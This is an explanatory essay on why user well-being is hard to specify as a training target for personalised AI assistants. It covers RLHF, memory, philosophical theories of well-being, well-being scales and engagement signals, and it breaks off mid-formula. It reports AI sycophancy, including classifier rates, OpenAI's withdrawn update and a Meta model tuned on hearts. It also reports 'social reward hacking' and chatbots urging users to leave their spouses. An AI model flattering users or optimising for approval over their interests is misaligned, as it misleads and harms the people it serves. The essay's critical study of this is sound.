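# Why "what is good for the user" is hard to specify as a target for personalised AI

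## The problem and the parts of the system

Personalised AI systems adjust their behaviour to one particular person. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika do this, and recommender systems did it earlier with videos and posts. A developer who wants such a system to be good for its user has to put that aim into a form that a training process can use. The available data are mostly records of behaviour, such as ratings, return visits and the length of conversations. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk of the Oxford Internet Institute and four co-authors argue that the aim itself is badly specified, even before anyone tries to measure it, because a user's wishes conflict with one another and change as the relationship with the system goes on.

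A woman has been seeing a man for two months and cannot tell whether he is serious. Every night she describes the latest sign to her AI assistant, such as a nine-hour wait for a reply or his vagueness about the weekend. The assistant tells her that he is probably just busy and that she shouldn't overthink it. She feels better, taps the thumbs-up and goes to sleep. This case is adapted from *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for assistants trained for long-term well-being. *Position* points out that the comforting answer need not be wrong on any single night. He may well be busy. The damage, if there is any, builds up over weeks in which relief lets her put off looking honestly at the situation, and a test that scores one answer at a time cannot detect it.

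Conversations about relationships seem to be a weak spot for current models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used its own automatic classifier in a study of personal guidance to look for sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts or the user's interests do not justify. The classifier found it in 9% of conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships, according to the study as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog.

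### How a chat model learns from preferences

A large language model begins as a program that predicts how a text continues. At that stage, it is more likely to continue a question than to answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and calendar trivia. Developers turn such a program into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

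Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that concerns taste and manner. Lambert breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's policy (the probabilities of its possible replies) to make high-scoring replies more likely.

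Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If raters choose a comforting reply over a probing one in 73 cases out of 100, the comforting reply's score ends up about one point higher. The score doesn't record why the raters chose as they did, or what happened to anyone the next day. Training then pushes up the average score, usually minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Developers need that penalty because the reward signal is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy optimised too hard for it scores well but does badly on what the score was meant to measure.

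The target is easier to specify for mathematics and code, because a program can often check the answer and set the reward, but no one has such a program for advice about a romantic relationship.

Commercial developers combine several rewards when they train a model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. This was one of several changes in an update that the company withdrew within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

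### What personalisation adds

Everything described so far produces one policy for all users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines personalisation as the process by which a system adapts its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. A model can use this information without having been trained on it. For example, tonight's input can include a summary of the woman's earlier conversations, and the model can adapt its reply accordingly. The paper distinguishes this memory-based form from a survey-based form, in which the summary comes from a questionnaire the user filled in beforehand.

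Developers can also personalise a model by retrieving memories from an external store or by fine-tuning, which is further training of the model itself (*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, 2026). Text in the input takes few resources and works immediately, but *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that long histories have to be compressed into summaries that lose detail, and that instructions alter surface behaviour more easily than underlying patterns of reasoning. Training a small add-on for each user changes the model's behaviour more deeply and suits stable preferences.

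Memory has become an ordinary product feature in about two years. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of things the user had asked the system to remember. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the product began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, including "insights" it gathers from them without being asked. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a later version that sorts memories into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, on a page where users can correct an entry or tell the system not to mention it. The woman in the example no longer has to explain who he is, but the system may also carry forward a note that she prefers gentle answers.

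Kirk and colleagues think such continuity changes the character of the exchange. They take three marks of a close relationship from social psychology: each party's behaviour affects the other's outcomes, neither party can be replaced without loss, and past dealings shape later ones. A chatbot that starts afresh every night barely shows any of these, but one that remembers can give the impression of all three. On their account, that impression is what matters, whether or not anything in the machine corresponds to it.

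An assistant that knows more about its user often seems to flatter them more, but the evidence is uneven. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that user memory profiles were associated with more agreement in post-trained models. The profiles had no such effect in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model builds poor profiles, and user context did not raise sycophancy in GPT 5.1. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. A system could as easily use what it knows about the woman to notice that she has asked the same question eleven nights in a row.

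### The loop

The parts form a loop. The designers start with a target, the outcome they want the system to bring about, which here is that the woman's life goes better. No one can compute that from a chat log, so they optimise a proxy instead, a measurable quantity such as the share of answers that users approve of. The reward comes from recorded behaviour, called the training signal, which here is her thumbs-up at eleven at night. Optimisation shifts the policy towards answers that get more thumbs-ups. She responds to the new policy, perhaps by coming back sooner. After some weeks she has grown used to quick relief, or has stopped asking her friends what they think, and the next signal comes from this changed user.

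*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of the middle of this loop. The team, at Meta, wanted to train on the reactions of real users instead of paid raters. They considered several signals and chose the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, but hearts are unambiguous and correlate with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The team trained a reward model on a million labelled examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three models, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In live tests, the two models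 trained with the extra reward drew 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the one trained without it. The team described the tone of these two models as more positive and bubbly.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that they use a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. But they checked the proxy against retention, which measures engagement, or how much people use the product. Our sleepless dater would score well on both hearts and retention, though neither measures whether she is better off.

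*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) identifies the assumption the loop depends on, which is that a person's preference during the conversation reliably indicates what will do them good later. This assumption is mostly harmless when the request is to fix a spreadsheet formula, but it gets weaker the longer the benefit takes to show.

The loop also runs at two speeds. Training on pooled feedback from many thousands of people changes the shared policy every few weeks or months, and one woman's thumbs-up has little effect on it. Her own memory profile can change overnight. Even if a developer froze the shared model, the exchange would keep adapting, because the input about her keeps growing and she keeps changing.

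### A target that moves

Kirk and colleagues make their claim while discussing social reward hacking, their name for an AI's use of social cues to win short-term reward at the expense of a user's long-term well-being. They see the central problem as "the under-specification (or misspecification) of the target within an individual's psychological ecosystem". This ecosystem consists of the user's preferences, feelings, beliefs, habits and relationships, which affect one another and change as the user interacts with the AI. In the example, changing one part affects others. Reassurance lowers the woman's anxiety, which gives her less reason to ask the man what he wants. Because she doesn't ask, she doesn't test her belief that he is merely busy, and she returns to the assistant the next time he goes silent.

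Kirk and colleagues start from a standard picture of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. People specify or demonstrate their goals, which the paper calls the reward function, and then judge whether the system meets them, which it calls the reward signal. To keep the problem tractable, researchers have usually assumed that the goals are stable, settled in advance and independent of the system. But a close relationship with an AI can change both the woman's goals (she wants more reassurance, sooner) and her judgement of whether the system meets them (a soothing reply comes to look like a perceptive one). Kirk and colleagues therefore describe alignment as a "non-stationary target".

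The system's own replies cause some of the drift in the user's wishes. Fresh data therefore reflect the effects of earlier replies along with her wishes, and the data alone are not enough to separate the two. Without this influence, the drift would be manageable, because the system could follow it with fresh data, as a recommender can follow changing tastes in music.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment of its own. How fast people change, and what changes them, are empirical questions, and personalisation may not be the main cause. When Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, how close participants felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on whether the system was personalised. Five days is short, but the result suggests that users can change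 even when the system has no memory of them.

Kirk and colleagues propose the term "socioaffective alignment" for alignment that takes this mutual influence into account. "Socio-" comes from the Latin *socius*, meaning companion, and "affective" means relating to emotion. Developmental psychologists already used the compound for matters such as attachment and the regulation of feelings. Kirk and colleagues compare it with the older "sociotechnical" approach, which focuses on the wider context of institutions, markets and cultures, and on conflicts between groups with different interests.

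Conflicts between people are the ones that personalisation promises to ease. One user likes formal prose and another likes slang, and a single reward model fitted to both serves neither. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* makes this complaint and recommends a model for each user. That works for style. (It does less where one user's gain is another person's loss; the man in the example has interests too, and he rates nothing.)

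The move does not resolve the conflict within the woman, because both sides of it are hers. Tonight she wants to be soothed, but in a month she may wish someone had asked what she would need to hear from him to feel sure. Two people with opposed wishes can each state their case, but her later self cannot rate tonight's answer, and that answer will partly determine who she becomes. Kirk and colleagues list this trade-off between present and future selves alongside two other dilemmas within a person: how to keep making one's own choices when a system keeps shaping them, and how to weigh an AI's company against that of other people.

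### Misspecified and under-specified targets

The phrase "under-specification (or misspecification)" groups together two faults that need different repairs. Let W be how good an outcome really is for the user, and T the score that the written target gives it. A target is misspecified if W and T rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. It is under-specified if T gives the same score to some pair of outcomes that differ in W.

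Suppose the developers write the target as "the user approves of the answer". The assistant can reply that he is probably just busy, which gets a thumbs-up nine times in ten, or ask what she has avoided asking him, which gets one six times in ten but would leave her clearer and calmer a month from now. The target ranks the comforting answer above the useful one. This ranking follows from the target itself, not from noise or a bug, so more data and stronger optimisation will only make the comforting answer more frequent.

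Two assistants could both earn approval eight times in ten. One drafts its user's messages to the man, and she sends them. The other talks through what its user wants to say and leaves the writing to her. After a month, the first user cannot manage an awkward conversation without help, but the second can. Both assistants score the same on the target, so which one the developers ship depends on something else, such as the starting model's tendencies, a quirk of the raters or the cost of running it. A live test would show a tie, and a team that tracked only approval would have no reason to look further.

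"The user's well-being" is under-specified as a target because it does not fix how much feeling calm tonight should count against seeing things clearly next month. Once a team replaces the phrase with something it can compute, that measure settles every such question, including those nobody considered, and may settle them wrongly. According to Anderson and colleagues, preference learning leaves open which preferences count, whose they are, over what period, and within what constraints. They say today's objective sets the period by default, ending it with the current turn.

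Adding a missing criterion can make the target worse for other users. The developers might reward assistants whose users grow more capable, which would break the tie in favour of the one that leaves the writing to her. But if the user is a man whose wife died last week and who wants company, the same criterion would rank teaching him to cope above comforting him.

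## What a person's good could be

The grieving man needed company more than lessons in coping, while the woman who asks every night about the man she is seeing may need something other than company. Both judgements rely on some idea of well-being, the philosophical term for what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the term covers what is ultimately good for someone. It leaves out things merely useful, such as a sleeping pill, and things good only in a moral sense, such as a donation that does nothing for the donor. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, which centre on pleasure, desire and a list of goods.

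### Pleasure and pain

Hedonists identify well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, made this more exact by rating each moment on a single dimension from bad to good, with a natural zero at "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". If u(t) is the rating at time t, the value of an episode is the integral of u(t) over its length, and objective happiness is the average of u(t) over a period.

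A hedonist's assistant would maximise the area under this curve for the rest of the user's life, which might not mean giving the comforting reply. Suppose each night's reassurance lifts the woman's mood by 3 points for two hours, a gain of 6 point-hours. Suppose also that asking the man where she stands would lower her mood by 5 points for 24 hours, a loss of 120 point-hours, but would end a background worry that lowers it by 1 point for the 16 hours she is awake each day. Asking would then gain 16 point-hours a day against 6 for reassurance, so its total would catch up after twelve days. The assistant would therefore reassure her if it counted only the next ten days, but encourage her to ask if it counted the next month.

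Bentham's hedonism has the awkward consequence that a barely conscious oyster with a faint, steady pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human who died at eighty. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are better in kind, as people who have known both sorts can tell. Critics object that if something like nobility makes those pleasures better, then pleasantness is no longer the only thing that makes a life good. A few hedonists accept that the oyster's life would be better. They would presumably also accept a companion app that kept someone mildly content for decades.

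The best-known objection is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. It would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you would not know you were in it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. An assistant could do something similar to the woman by keeping her convinced for years that the man adores her. If she never found out the truth, a hedonist would have to count those years as good ones.

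Hedonists have mostly replied by attacking the intuition against plugging in. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things staying as they are, best explains the refusal. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists other factors that critics have blamed, including doubts that the machine would work and reluctance to abandon loved ones. Some people also refuse for reasons a hedonist can accept, because their complaint is about pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that in one test of Nozick's original scenario, in which people come out every two years, 9% of those who refused said, roughly, that coming out would be depressing. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, ran several experiments in search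 of a less biased scenario.

Status quo bias is less useful to the hedonist in the case of the deceived woman, because her status quo is the comfortable belief and the bias would favour leaving her in it. Anyone who still thinks she is worse off deceived must have some other reason. A hedonist can reply that we have learned to value truth because it usually brings pleasure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the strongest defence.

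### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists say a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, with stronger desires counting for more. Economists adopted this view because choices can reveal preferences, whereas pleasures are hard to observe and harder to compare. Training a chat model on people's choices between answers is attractive for the same reason.

The theory supports the use of thumbs-up data less than it seems to. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) explains that, on the standard version, what counts is whether the desired thing happens, even if the person feels no fulfilment. The woman wants comfort at eleven at night, and the reply supplies it. She also wants the man to be serious, which telling her that he is does nothing to bring about, and she wants to know where she stands. An assistant that maximised the fulfilment of her actual desires would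 have to weigh all of these, but her rating mostly reflects the first.

The philosopher Derek Parfit constructed the standard counterexample to the view that well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, the drug will give you no pleasure, and you will always have a free supply. On this view, you should accept. A system that taught its user to crave reassurance and then supplied it every night would also score well. Parfit proposes counting only desires about one's life as a whole, and the woman presumably doesn't want a life of asking a chatbot whether she is loved. Heathwood points out that some people have no such desires, and suggests counting only what a person finds truly appealing. The psychologist Kent Berridge has argued that people can want something without liking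 it, particularly in addiction, and a log of return visits cannot distinguish wanting from liking.

Desires about a whole life can also be based on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery who could become a cook or a gardener but remains a monk because he has no idea what the other lives are like. Many desire theorists therefore appeal to informed desires, meaning what the person would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. Heathwood gives the example of a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become allergic to cherries. If he were fully informed, he would probably no longer want it.

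Heathwood prefers the simpler answer that eating the pie is good for the man in itself but frustrates many of his later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. On this view, each comforting reply in the nightly reassurance does the woman a little good, and the assistant has to estimate how much it frustrates her other desires.

An assistant that maximised informed desires would have to predict what the woman would want if she knew everything about the man and about herself. Even if the prediction were correct, acting on it might not benefit her. The philosopher James Griffin remarked that a fully educated version of himself might love caviar, yet giving him caviar now would not benefit him. The usual solution is to ask what an ideal adviser, a fully informed version of the person, would want for their actual, uninformed self. The woman's adviser might know that the man is losing interest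 and still want the assistant to let her sleep tonight and raise the matter on Saturday. But an adviser could also despise the person they used to be and wish them ill. If we stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for her, the account becomes circular, because it defines her good as what someone who wants her good would want.

A fully informed person may still have strange desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that a life of counting would be best for her. Others think the case suggests that desire theories have the explanation backwards, since people generally want things because they think them good. The objection becomes more pressing when an assistant has helped create the desire it then fulfils.

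### Goods on a list

Objective-list theorists name several things that make a life better. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, proposes friendship and other affectionate relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. Only friendship and achievement appear on both lists. Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs because it seldom gives lasting satisfaction. He leaves out virtue because it too often goes unrewarded. Fletcher suggests that listing knowledge separately might count the same benefit twice, since achievement may already cover the cases where knowledge seems good for someone.

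An assistant built on either list would have to promote several goods at once. The comforting reply would give the woman pleasure, but she may lose some self-respect if she comes to feel unable to ask a simple question, and some friendship if she stops talking to her friends. Reichlin's list adds knowledge and autonomy, which are both reasons for her to find out. But Fletcher sets no relative weights and Reichlin sets no fixed ranking, so the assistant couldn't use either list to decide how much lost sleep to accept in exchange for a clearer view of the man.

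A list of goods can seem arbitrary. Fletcher replies that all explanation stops somewhere, and that a hedonist has no deeper account of why pleasure is good. To test whether something belongs on the list, he suggests imagining two people whose lives contain the same goods in the same amounts, then adding the candidate to one of them. If that person now seems better off, that is some evidence that it belongs. To test knowledge, for example, one could imagine two women who are equally calm and equally loved by their friends, only one of whom knows the truth about the man she is seeing.

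Reichlin goes further and puts a good on the list if most people want it most of the time, those who have it welcome it, the satisfaction lasts, people can come to appreciate a benefit they had overlooked, and they miss it deeply when they lose it. Nightly reassurance passes some of these tests, since most anxious people want and welcome it, and might miss it badly. It fails the test of lasting satisfaction if the relief wears off by the next silence.

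A harder objection is that a list can count something as good for a person who does not value it. Peter Railton called such a view of someone's good "intolerably alienated". Fletcher answers that every item on his list involves some favourable attitude; friendship, for example, requires affection. Reichlin finds this insufficient, because a person can be fond of a friend without ever having wanted friendship. He replies instead that most people come to value the goods on his list once they have experienced them, though he concedes that some never will.

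Reichlin's criterion concerns most people, and he allows that autonomy may be worth less to someone tormented by making decisions. That concession matters more for a personalised assistant than for a general theory, because a developer who adopted his whole list would still need to find out how much each item matters to each user.

Eudaimonic theories, named after the Greek word for flourishing, add an explanation of what belongs on the list. Aristotle argued that a being's good lies in performing its characteristic activity well, and that for humans this activity is reasoning. An assistant guided by this view would try to develop the woman's judgement and honesty with herself, even on evenings when she would prefer to be soothed. The standard objection is that an admirable person may not be doing what is best for themselves. Aristotle's defenders can point to his detailed portraits of virtuous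 and vicious lives, which give some independent reason to think that the virtuous person is better off. Reichlin avoids the dispute by defending his list without any theory of human perfection.

### Three needs and three dilemmas

Kirk and colleagues use Basic Psychological Needs Theory, a psychological account of three things people need to do well, rather than choosing among these philosophical theories. Competence is the experience of mastering a task or domain, which Kirk and colleagues take to include the ability to change one's own behaviour and surroundings. Autonomy is the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own. Relatedness is the experience of belonging and feeling connected to other people. The three needs resemble a short objective list, though psychologists defend them with evidence about how people fare. That evidence depends on some measure of faring well,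 so it cannot by itself settle which philosophical theory is right.

Each of the three dilemmas that Kirk and colleagues describe makes one need harder to meet. The conflict between a user's present and future selves concerns competence. An assistant that does things for its user satisfies this need only shallowly, because the user gets the result without getting better at producing it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that designers could add friction, such as small barriers to asking for AI help, so that users keep their abilities. They leave open how much less a benefit next year should count than the same benefit today.

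A user's autonomy depends partly on where their own judgment ends and the system's influence begins. People accept advice more readily from those they feel close and similar to, so an assistant that feels like a friend has more influence than a search engine with the same information. It can use that influence well, for example by helping a user sort through too many options. But if the woman decides to leave the man after forty conversations, researchers have no agreed way to tell whether the assistant helped her reach her own decision or led her to one that was never really hers.

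The third dilemma is between AI companionship and human bonds, and it concerns the need for relatedness. An AI companion can relieve loneliness, but it can also interfere with human relationships, either directly, as when chatbots have told people to leave their wives, or indirectly, if company without conflict makes people worse at compromise. Loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI, so the people who get the most relief may also be the most likely to withdraw further from others.

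A single answer can help with one need and hurt another. Suppose the assistant that drafts the woman's messages writes a warm, tactful one. She sends it, the man rings that evening, and they have their first real conversation in a week. This improves her relatedness but not her competence. The effect on her autonomy depends on whether the message expresses what she meant.

Denton and colleagues find similar tensions in their review of research on four facets of well-being: cognitive capacity, social health, affective well-being, and identity and agency. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can make a person more confident in the real one, but repeatedly handing such problems to the AI may weaken the skills that relationships require.

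### What the scales ask

Measures of momentary affect come closest to the hedonist's curve. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people during the day to report what they are doing and how they feel. The woman would report feeling calm if prompted just after the assistant's reply, but at three in the afternoon she might report checking her phone. With enough prompts, her average rating would be informative, but it would not show whether her calm rests on a false belief. A single rating can also hide mixed feelings. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a woman in labour, who may be both in great pain and extremely happy.

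How people remember an experience can differ from how it felt at the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, Kahneman concluded that how long an experience lasts has essentially no effect on how people evaluate it afterwards. The woman could therefore remember one week of waiting much as she would remember three, though the hedonist's integral would differ threefold. The same organisation's *Steps Toward a Science of Well-Being* concludes that researchers need to measure experienced happiness and reported life satisfaction separately.

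The Satisfaction With Life Scale measures people's reflective judgements of their lives. They rate five statements about their life as a whole, such as that it is close to their ideal and that they have obtained the important things they want. This is close to Parfit's desires about a whole life. The scale is too general to isolate the effect of one relationship or one assistant, and people can change the standard they use to answer. *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* lists this recalibration among the obstacles to treating life-satisfaction answers as a measure of satisfied preferences. If the woman came to expect less from men, her score could rise even if nothing else in her life improved.

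On the WHO-5, a short index from the World Health Organization, people rate how often in the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken rested, and found daily life interesting. An assistant that soothes the woman to sleep could raise her scores for calm and rest. The index has no question about other people or about whether she is making her own decisions.

The psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA scheme has five parts: positive emotion, engagement (absorption in what one is doing, not time spent in an app), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire based on the scheme, scores each part separately. It covers far more of an objective list than the WHO-5, but it has no separate score for autonomy, so a user with relationships and accomplishments could score well even if she lets an assistant make most of her choices.

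Loneliness scales typically measure how often someone feels isolated, left out or lacking in companionship, regardless of what relieves those feelings. A companion app could lower a user's score while their friends stopped calling, and the result would look like success on this scale.

### How weights change the winner

A developer who used several of these measures would still have to combine them. Suppose two assistants serve comparable groups of users for three months, and researchers convert three measures to scales from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The figures are invented.

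| | Calm in the evening | Life satisfaction | Connection to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting assistant | 80 | 55 | 45 |
| Questioning assistant | 60 | 60 | 65 |

With equal weights, the comforting assistant averages 60 and the questioning one about 61.7. If the team raises the weight on calm from a third to 0.4 and gives the other two measures 0.3 each, the comforting assistant scores 62 and the questioning one 61.5. The order flips at a weight on calm of about 0.385, if the other two measures share the rest equally. Both rankings use the same results, so no experiment on users could show whether the weight on calm should be above or below 0.385.

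Even with equal weights, the result can depend on how the measures are scaled, so equal weighting is not a neutral choice. Researchers often divide each measure by its typical spread across people before averaging, so that one measure does not dominate because its scores vary more. Suppose the spreads are 10 points for calm, 15 for life satisfaction and 20 for connection. The comforting assistant is then 2 units ahead on calm, a third of a unit behind on life satisfaction and 1 unit behind on connection. With equal weights, it now wins, though it lost on the raw scores.

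Some comparisons do not need weights. If an assistant that reassured the woman and then asked her one good question scored 82, 62 and 66, it would beat both others on every measure. Weights matter only when a higher score on one measure comes with a lower score on another.

### Is there a single target?

Theories of well-being disagree, but one of them might be true, so there could still be a single target. A hedonist can say that pleasure is the only thing to maximise and that questionnaires measure it poorly. On this view, the weights in the example are guesses about how much each measure contributes to pleasure over a lifetime, and better data would correct them.

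For this to succeed, the hedonist has to explain away the deceived woman and the experience machine. The hedonist also needs a common scale for pleasures as different as eating a hamburger and reading Shakespeare, which seem to share no single feeling. Defenders reply that colours also differ from one another, yet all are colours. The measurement must also work in principle. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read proposes two conditions for judging a stretch of life by the feelings within it. The measurement must capture every relevant aspect of momentary experience, and the stretch must be independent of others it might be combined with. An evening with the assistant fails the second condition, because tonight's reply affects how the user feels when there is no reply tomorrow. The hedonist would therefore need to evaluate much longer stretches, perhaps the whole life.

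Kahneman offers only uncertain support for hedonism. He already wrote in 1999 that a purely hedonic concept of momentary utility would be inadequate. *Developments in the measurement of subjective well-being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) recommended distinguishing several conceptions of utility rather than presuming a single one. In a 2018 interview, he said that satisfaction with the story people tell about their lives matters much more to them than moment-to-moment experience. His change of mind does not refute hedonism, but the case for the single curve can now rely less on his authority.

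Pluralists say that the components of a good life cannot all be measured on one scale. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon included personal relations and success in one's rational aims among these components, and doubted that anyone would ever find a theory for comparing them, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people nevertheless compare them regularly, for instance when deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from family and friends.

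Having several goods does not rule out a single target. If the woman could consistently rank all the possible courses of her life, then under mild technical conditions one mathematical function could represent her ranking, however many goods went into it. The pluralist must therefore show that some pairs of options have no ranking. Suppose she can't say whether staying with the man or taking a post abroad would be better for her. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary abroad should make the post better. If it doesn't, the options were not equal, yet neither was better, and giving each option a single number cannot represent that. A defender of the single target will say that one option really is better and she doesn't know which. The pluralist therefore needs cases in which she would still be unable to rank the options with full information. Such cases seem likely to me when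 the options are whole lives, but harder to establish when they are two replies from an AI.

Developers may not need to wait until this debate is settled. Anderson and colleagues do not commit to a single doctrine of well-being. They propose separate training targets, including truthfulness, support and agency, and explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation. An assistant could follow a rule against telling the woman that the man is probably busy when the evidence suggests otherwise, even if its developers did not know what her good ultimately consists in.

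This approach works only if people with different theories can accept the same limits. Informed-desire theorists and most list theorists would readily accept a rule against unfounded reassurance. A hedonist would accept it as a rule of thumb, because false comfort usually ends badly. The developers also need to be able to detect violations, and some limits still require them to weigh one good against another. For example, if the assistant should point out that she has asked the same question many nights running, someone has to decide how many. Speaking up after three nights rather than thirty would give her less comfort but raise the problem about four weeks sooner.

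Limits also leave many permitted options unranked. The assistant that drafts the woman's messages and the one that helps her write her own can both be truthful, supportive and free of manipulation. To choose between them, the developers need a further rule, such as weighing competence against ease or letting her pick. A theory of well-being does not by itself justify overriding her choice, since a person can hold a demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all interference in how they live.

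## What user signals leave out, and what optimisation does with the gap

Developers already do something close to letting the woman pick between the two assistants, except that they infer her pick from records of her behaviour. Each kind of record comes from different people at a different moment, so each leaves out something different.

### What each signal records

| Signal | Who gives it | When | What it can show | What it misses |
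|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Every user, without trying | During the conversation | What holds attention | Whether the user wanted to stay |
| Return visits | Every user | Days or weeks later | That the product seemed worth opening again | Which reply helped, if any |
| Thumbs-up | The few users who bother | Just after a reply | Relief, pleasure, thanks | Everyone who stays silent |
| Choice between two replies | Usually a paid rater | While reading both | Which reply reads better | What happens to the person who asked |
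| Survey | A sample of users | After an item, or at intervals | Reasons and second thoughts | Users outside the sample |

Time spent is the most plentiful of these signals and probably the hardest to interpret. The woman might talk to the assistant for forty minutes because she is working something out, because it keeps misunderstanding her, or because each reply gives her something new to worry about.

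A return visit is more deliberate than another minute in a conversation already under way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, defines retention as a measure of the active choice to use a platform. But users can also stop returning because the assistant helped them. If the woman asks the man where she stands and gets an answer, she may have nothing left to ask the assistant, and her departure looks the same in the data as that of a user who left in disgust. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets reward continued interaction even when less of it would be better.

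Developers can train directly on thumbs-ups and hearts because each one applies to a single reply, but users give them unevenly. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Users also rarely reward refusals, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to correct ones. Filtering out such examples helped little, and the team relied on a separate safety reward to offset the problem.

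When a rater chooses between two replies to the same request, their preference must come from the replies rather than the user's mood that day. But developers mostly collect these choices from paid raters, who may not share ordinary users' priorities, as Han and colleagues point out.

Surveys let people give their reasons. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a user who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys could be responding to the event, the artist or the dress. A platform can also survey a random sample of users, which matters because a small share of users accounts for most clicks and likes. Few users answer, so platforms train models to predict how the rest would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation.

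Platforms also ask users broader questions, about their well-being or the platform as a whole. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to a ranking rarely shift the answers enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. Either rankings have little effect on well-being or the questions aren't sensitive enough to pick it up, and the experiments can't show which.

Developers who instead train on behaviour have to infer what people want from what they do. They usually rely on revealed preference, the assumption that people choose what they want.

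### Two systems in one person

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who act against their own preferences. It introduces the model with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl without knowing whether the guest loves chips or hopes someone will take them away. The company in the model similarly tries only to benefit its users, and still goes wrong because it can observe what they do but not how much they benefit.

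The model splits a user into an impulsive "system 1", which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective "system 2", which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. The model needs some standard of benefit, and most people would probably accept this one in a case like eating potato chips, though a hedonist might object that system 1's pleasure also counts.

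The user consumes items one after another. The items were posts and videos in the original, but they could be replies from an assistant. Four quantities matter:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
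- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without deciding anything.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested, and the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. In the second, system 2 has had enough but can leave only when system 1 lets go. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring no value and cost W each. If T is the length of the session and S the user's net benefit, their expected values are

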